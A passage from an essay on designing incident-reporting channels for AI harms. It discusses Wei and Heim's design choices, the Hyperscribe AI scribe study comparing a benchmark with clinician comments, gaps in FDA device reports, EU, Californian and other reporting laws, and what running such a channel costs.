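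People also tend to complain to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A national office that collects reports of AI harms would therefore miss most complaints unless hospitals, law firms and app companies passed them on.

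The employer is probably the best first recipient for practitioner reports. A hospital, for example, can compare a disputed note with the patient's record, knows how many notes its AI scribe drafted, and can confirm that the reporter is a doctor. But its managers chose the scribe and may not want to hear that they chose badly. An outside body that receives copies of the reports can check whether the hospital is ignoring a problem and compare the hospital with others.

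### Learning or blame

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries and identified seven design choices:

- the system's purpose
- who sends and receives reports
- the type of incident
- whether the system covers hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what happens afterwards

A reporting system's purpose constrains most of its other design choices. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, while one meant to hold companies to account needs the power to punish. Few systems do both, because people don't volunteer information that could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both aims may need separate systems.

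Compulsory reporting suits severe events, especially those a company would prefer to keep quiet. One study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. But some state laws exempted encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

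A developer could use a similar manoeuvre to get around an AI law that covered only harm "caused by" AI. It could argue that a patient's delusions came from an existing illness, which would often be hard to disprove with the current evidence. Drug law avoids this problem by covering suspected reactions.

Voluntary reporting is better at collecting near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. But voluntary systems need willing participants. NASA also runs one for US railways, modelled on the aviation system, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they considered it ineffective.

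Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener, because these companies compete fiercely and guard technical information. The industry also has almost no unions, which help the FAA run some of its other programmes. This is a good argument against relying on developers' goodwill, but a weaker one against a channel for doctors or lawyers, who could describe what a tool did without the developer's permission. Their employers' support would matter more, since the employer often holds the records.

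An anonymous channel protects reporters most because nobody knows who they are, but nobody can call them either unless they leave a number. It is also easy to abuse. The hoaxer who invented a food-delivery company's "desperation score" could have filled in an anonymous form as easily as he wrote a Reddit post. In a confidential channel, the recipient knows the reporter's name but doesn't pass it on. This is usually the better choice for practitioners, because a reviewer can confirm their job and ask questions before removing their details. A company that is legally required to report normally has to identify itself.

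Confidentiality encourages reporting only if reporters trust it, and they may still fear reprisals even when a system is fully anonymous. Gailmard and colleagues list the legal protections in 11 US reporting systems. The AI Incident Database offers no formal protection, so a programmer who sends it a log from work has to trust that the employer won't object. Gailmard and colleagues also suggest giving participants industry-wide data, technical help or something else useful in return.

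### A comment channel beside a benchmark

Researchers seldom run a formal evaluation and a reporting channel on the same product at once. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes doing so for Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by the US company Canvas Medical. Hyperscribe listens to a visit and makes separate entries in the patient's electronic record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription.

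The benchmark had 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits and 87 from an AI model. Two clinicians independently wrote criteria for a good note in each case, and software scored each version of Hyperscribe against those criteria. The clinicians' work took 919 hours. Separately, clinicians using Hyperscribe with real patients sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. Unlike the comment box in the California study of scribes, this channel linked every comment to a record of the company's investigation.

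Eight comments were complaints that Hyperscribe had confused the speakers. In one note, it had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own history. Engineers traced the fault to vague instructions at the step that turns a transcript into planned record entries. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. After these changes, only two more comments mentioned the problem. A drop from eight to two would be weak evidence by itself that the changes worked, but it is more convincing because the engineers had found a specific cause.

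Some of the clinicians who wrote the benchmark's criteria had noticed this kind of fault when Hyperscribe recorded a doctor's personal anecdotes as the patient's history. But each benchmark case included a ready-made transcript, so the better speech recognition probably couldn't have affected the scores.

The benchmark could not detect faults in the controls. Twenty-two comments were about controls and workflow, including one from a clinician who could not stop a paused recording without resuming it first. The company redesigned the buttons and added a status display. This is the study's clearest example of a channel finding what an evaluation missed, though a trial with a few doctors would probably have found these faults too.

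Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. The benchmark scores followed a different pattern.

| Version tested | Median score | Score that a quarter of notes fell below |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate handling of each section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
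| Newer AI models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median score barely moved until the company updated the underlying AI models, even though earlier versions included the kinds of changes it was making in response to complaints. The benchmark may have missed real improvements, since a fix that greatly improves 5% of notes may matter to the doctors who write them but leave the median where it was. Or the fixes may have done little, and clinicians became happier because of the newer models. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models contributed more to the scores than the prompts and data structure did. If those models reached clinicians before December, they may also explain part of the fall in complaints.

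The monthly percentages may rest on as few as 14 comments in September, 11 of them error reports, and 20 in December, six of them error reports. If the comments were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 75 times, so the drop is probably real. But the percentages measure what people wrote, not how often the scribe failed, and clinicians who disliked Hyperscribe may have stopped using it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the comments came from early adopters and may over-represent unusually engaged users.

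They also had an interest in a good result, since four of the nine worked for Canvas Medical. The company itself decided what each complaint meant. Its recorded outcomes include six improvements and seven cases of "customer education", in which it concluded that the system worked as designed and the user had expected something else. An independent reviewer might have classified some of those seven cases as design faults.

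Counting comments by theme also hides how serious each one is. The study's example of a problem that needed longer research is "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)". If information from one patient can enter another's record, a single report of it deserves more attention than all 18 complaints that notes were too wordy or too brief.

The study does not match individual faults across the two sources, so it can't show the overlap needed to estimate, by capture-recapture, how many faults both missed. It does suggest that the sources are useful for different things. The benchmark could compare seven versions on the same cases, which the 107 scattered comments could not, and the comments covered parts of the product that the benchmark left out.

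### What the FDA's device reports leave out

Legal duties and standard forms don't guarantee useful reports. The FDA requires medical device manufacturers to report certain failures, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. Its device database, MAUDE, includes reports about AI products such as software that reads medical scans.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 of these reports. Even important fields were often blank or contained only "No information", and the study concludes that these gaps make it difficult to analyse the devices' safety statistically. Follow-up calls like those NASA's analysts make could fill some of the gaps, but only while the reporter still remembers the event and the hospital still has the logs.

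Researchers also struggle to find the right reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* searched several regulators' databases and found that the naming system for devices had no codes for AI. The researchers had to adapt each search and screen many results by hand, and automated text analysis was not accurate enough to do the screening for them. The level of detail varied between countries and between individual reports.

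Identifying an AI device still doesn't show that the AI failed. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched reports to AI products by manufacturer and device name, then used standard codes for the type of problem. One code covers software, including both ordinary programs and AI systems. Suppose a hospital reports that a scanner's software "missed a lesion". The AI may have misread the image, or an ordinary program may have failed to send the image to the AI. Without a log or a description of what appeared on the screen, a reviewer can't tell which happened.

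Low counts are therefore hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered AI devices that the FDA had cleared up to July 2023. After they went on sale, 5.2% had reports of adverse events and 5.8% were recalled, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may have been safer, or their failures may have been harder to recognise. More devices were recalled than had reports of adverse events, so manufacturers must have recalled at least a few without any such report.

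### The law gives frontline staff little to use

Recent AI laws put most of the duty to report on companies. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Under the European Commission's draft form, companies at first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive cause in a final report. This is sensible because a company that had to establish the cause first might miss the deadline or guess.

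The duty excludes near misses, so nobody has to report an AI scribe's wrong dose if a doctor corrects it in time. Article 85 allows anyone in the EU to complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but an AI system can make a harmful mistake even if its developer has broken no rule.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report such incidents to the office. A psychiatrist could do so, but few patients' cases would meet the law's narrow definition. New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

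Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. This requirement covers ordinary complaints that the EU and Californian duties leave out, but it doesn't ensure that anyone outside the company sees the reports.

Health workers can often use older schemes to report AI failures. In the United States they can report a faulty device to the FDA, and in Britain to the Yellow Card scheme, which covers devices as well as drugs. For AI, both require the product to count as a medical device. Diagnostic software usually does, but a scribe that only drafts notes may not, and a general chatbot that a patient uses at home is even further from the usual definition. Lawyers and programmers have no comparable national scheme for AI failures.

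### What a good channel costs

Reading reports takes a lot of time. If each of NASA's two screening analysts spent five minutes on a report (an invented figure), the 8,846 reports from February 2026 would take about 1,470 hours, or roughly a month's work for ten people, not counting phone calls or detailed study. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had sent a report each week, that would have been 8,000 reports, nearly as many as NASA received in all of February.

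Software could sort and group reports, but an automated filter may discard an unusual report that matters. It would be safer for software to merge duplicates and handle routine complaints, while people read every report of serious harm and a random sample of the rest. Staff could use the sample to estimate how many important reports the software was missing.

Doctors also have limited time, so they are unlikely to describe every misspelled drug name, and a long form will discourage the busiest of them. A button that attaches the draft, the version number and the doctor's correction would require little typing. It would send patient information too, so a hospital would have to decide who could see it. People may stop reporting if they never learn what came of their reports. NASA addresses this with a monthly newsletter of lessons from recent reports, which attracts over 1.5 million reads a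 year.

Liability is harder to solve because a waiver like the FAA's removes only a regulator's penalty, and a doctor who admits to signing a wrong dose may be more worried about a lawsuit. Legislators could keep such reports out of court, which would encourage honesty but might deprive an injured patient of evidence. A reasonable compromise would protect the report while leaving the medical record and the scribe's logs available to the patient's lawyer. The doctor could then report without creating new evidence against herself, and the patient would keep any evidence that would have existed without the report.

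Vendors can also gain too much influence over a channel. They have the technical knowledge to investigate faults, so excluding them would leave many reports unexplained. But a vendor that runs the form, classifies the complaints and publishes the results can make a product look safer without improving it. Hospitals could reduce this risk by keeping copies of every report and having an independent clinician review a sample of those the vendor dismissed as misunderstandings. A contract could also require the vendor to tell all its customers about a serious fault that one of them had found. In 1974, the crew of the TWA flight did not receive a warning that had gone only to another airline's pilots.
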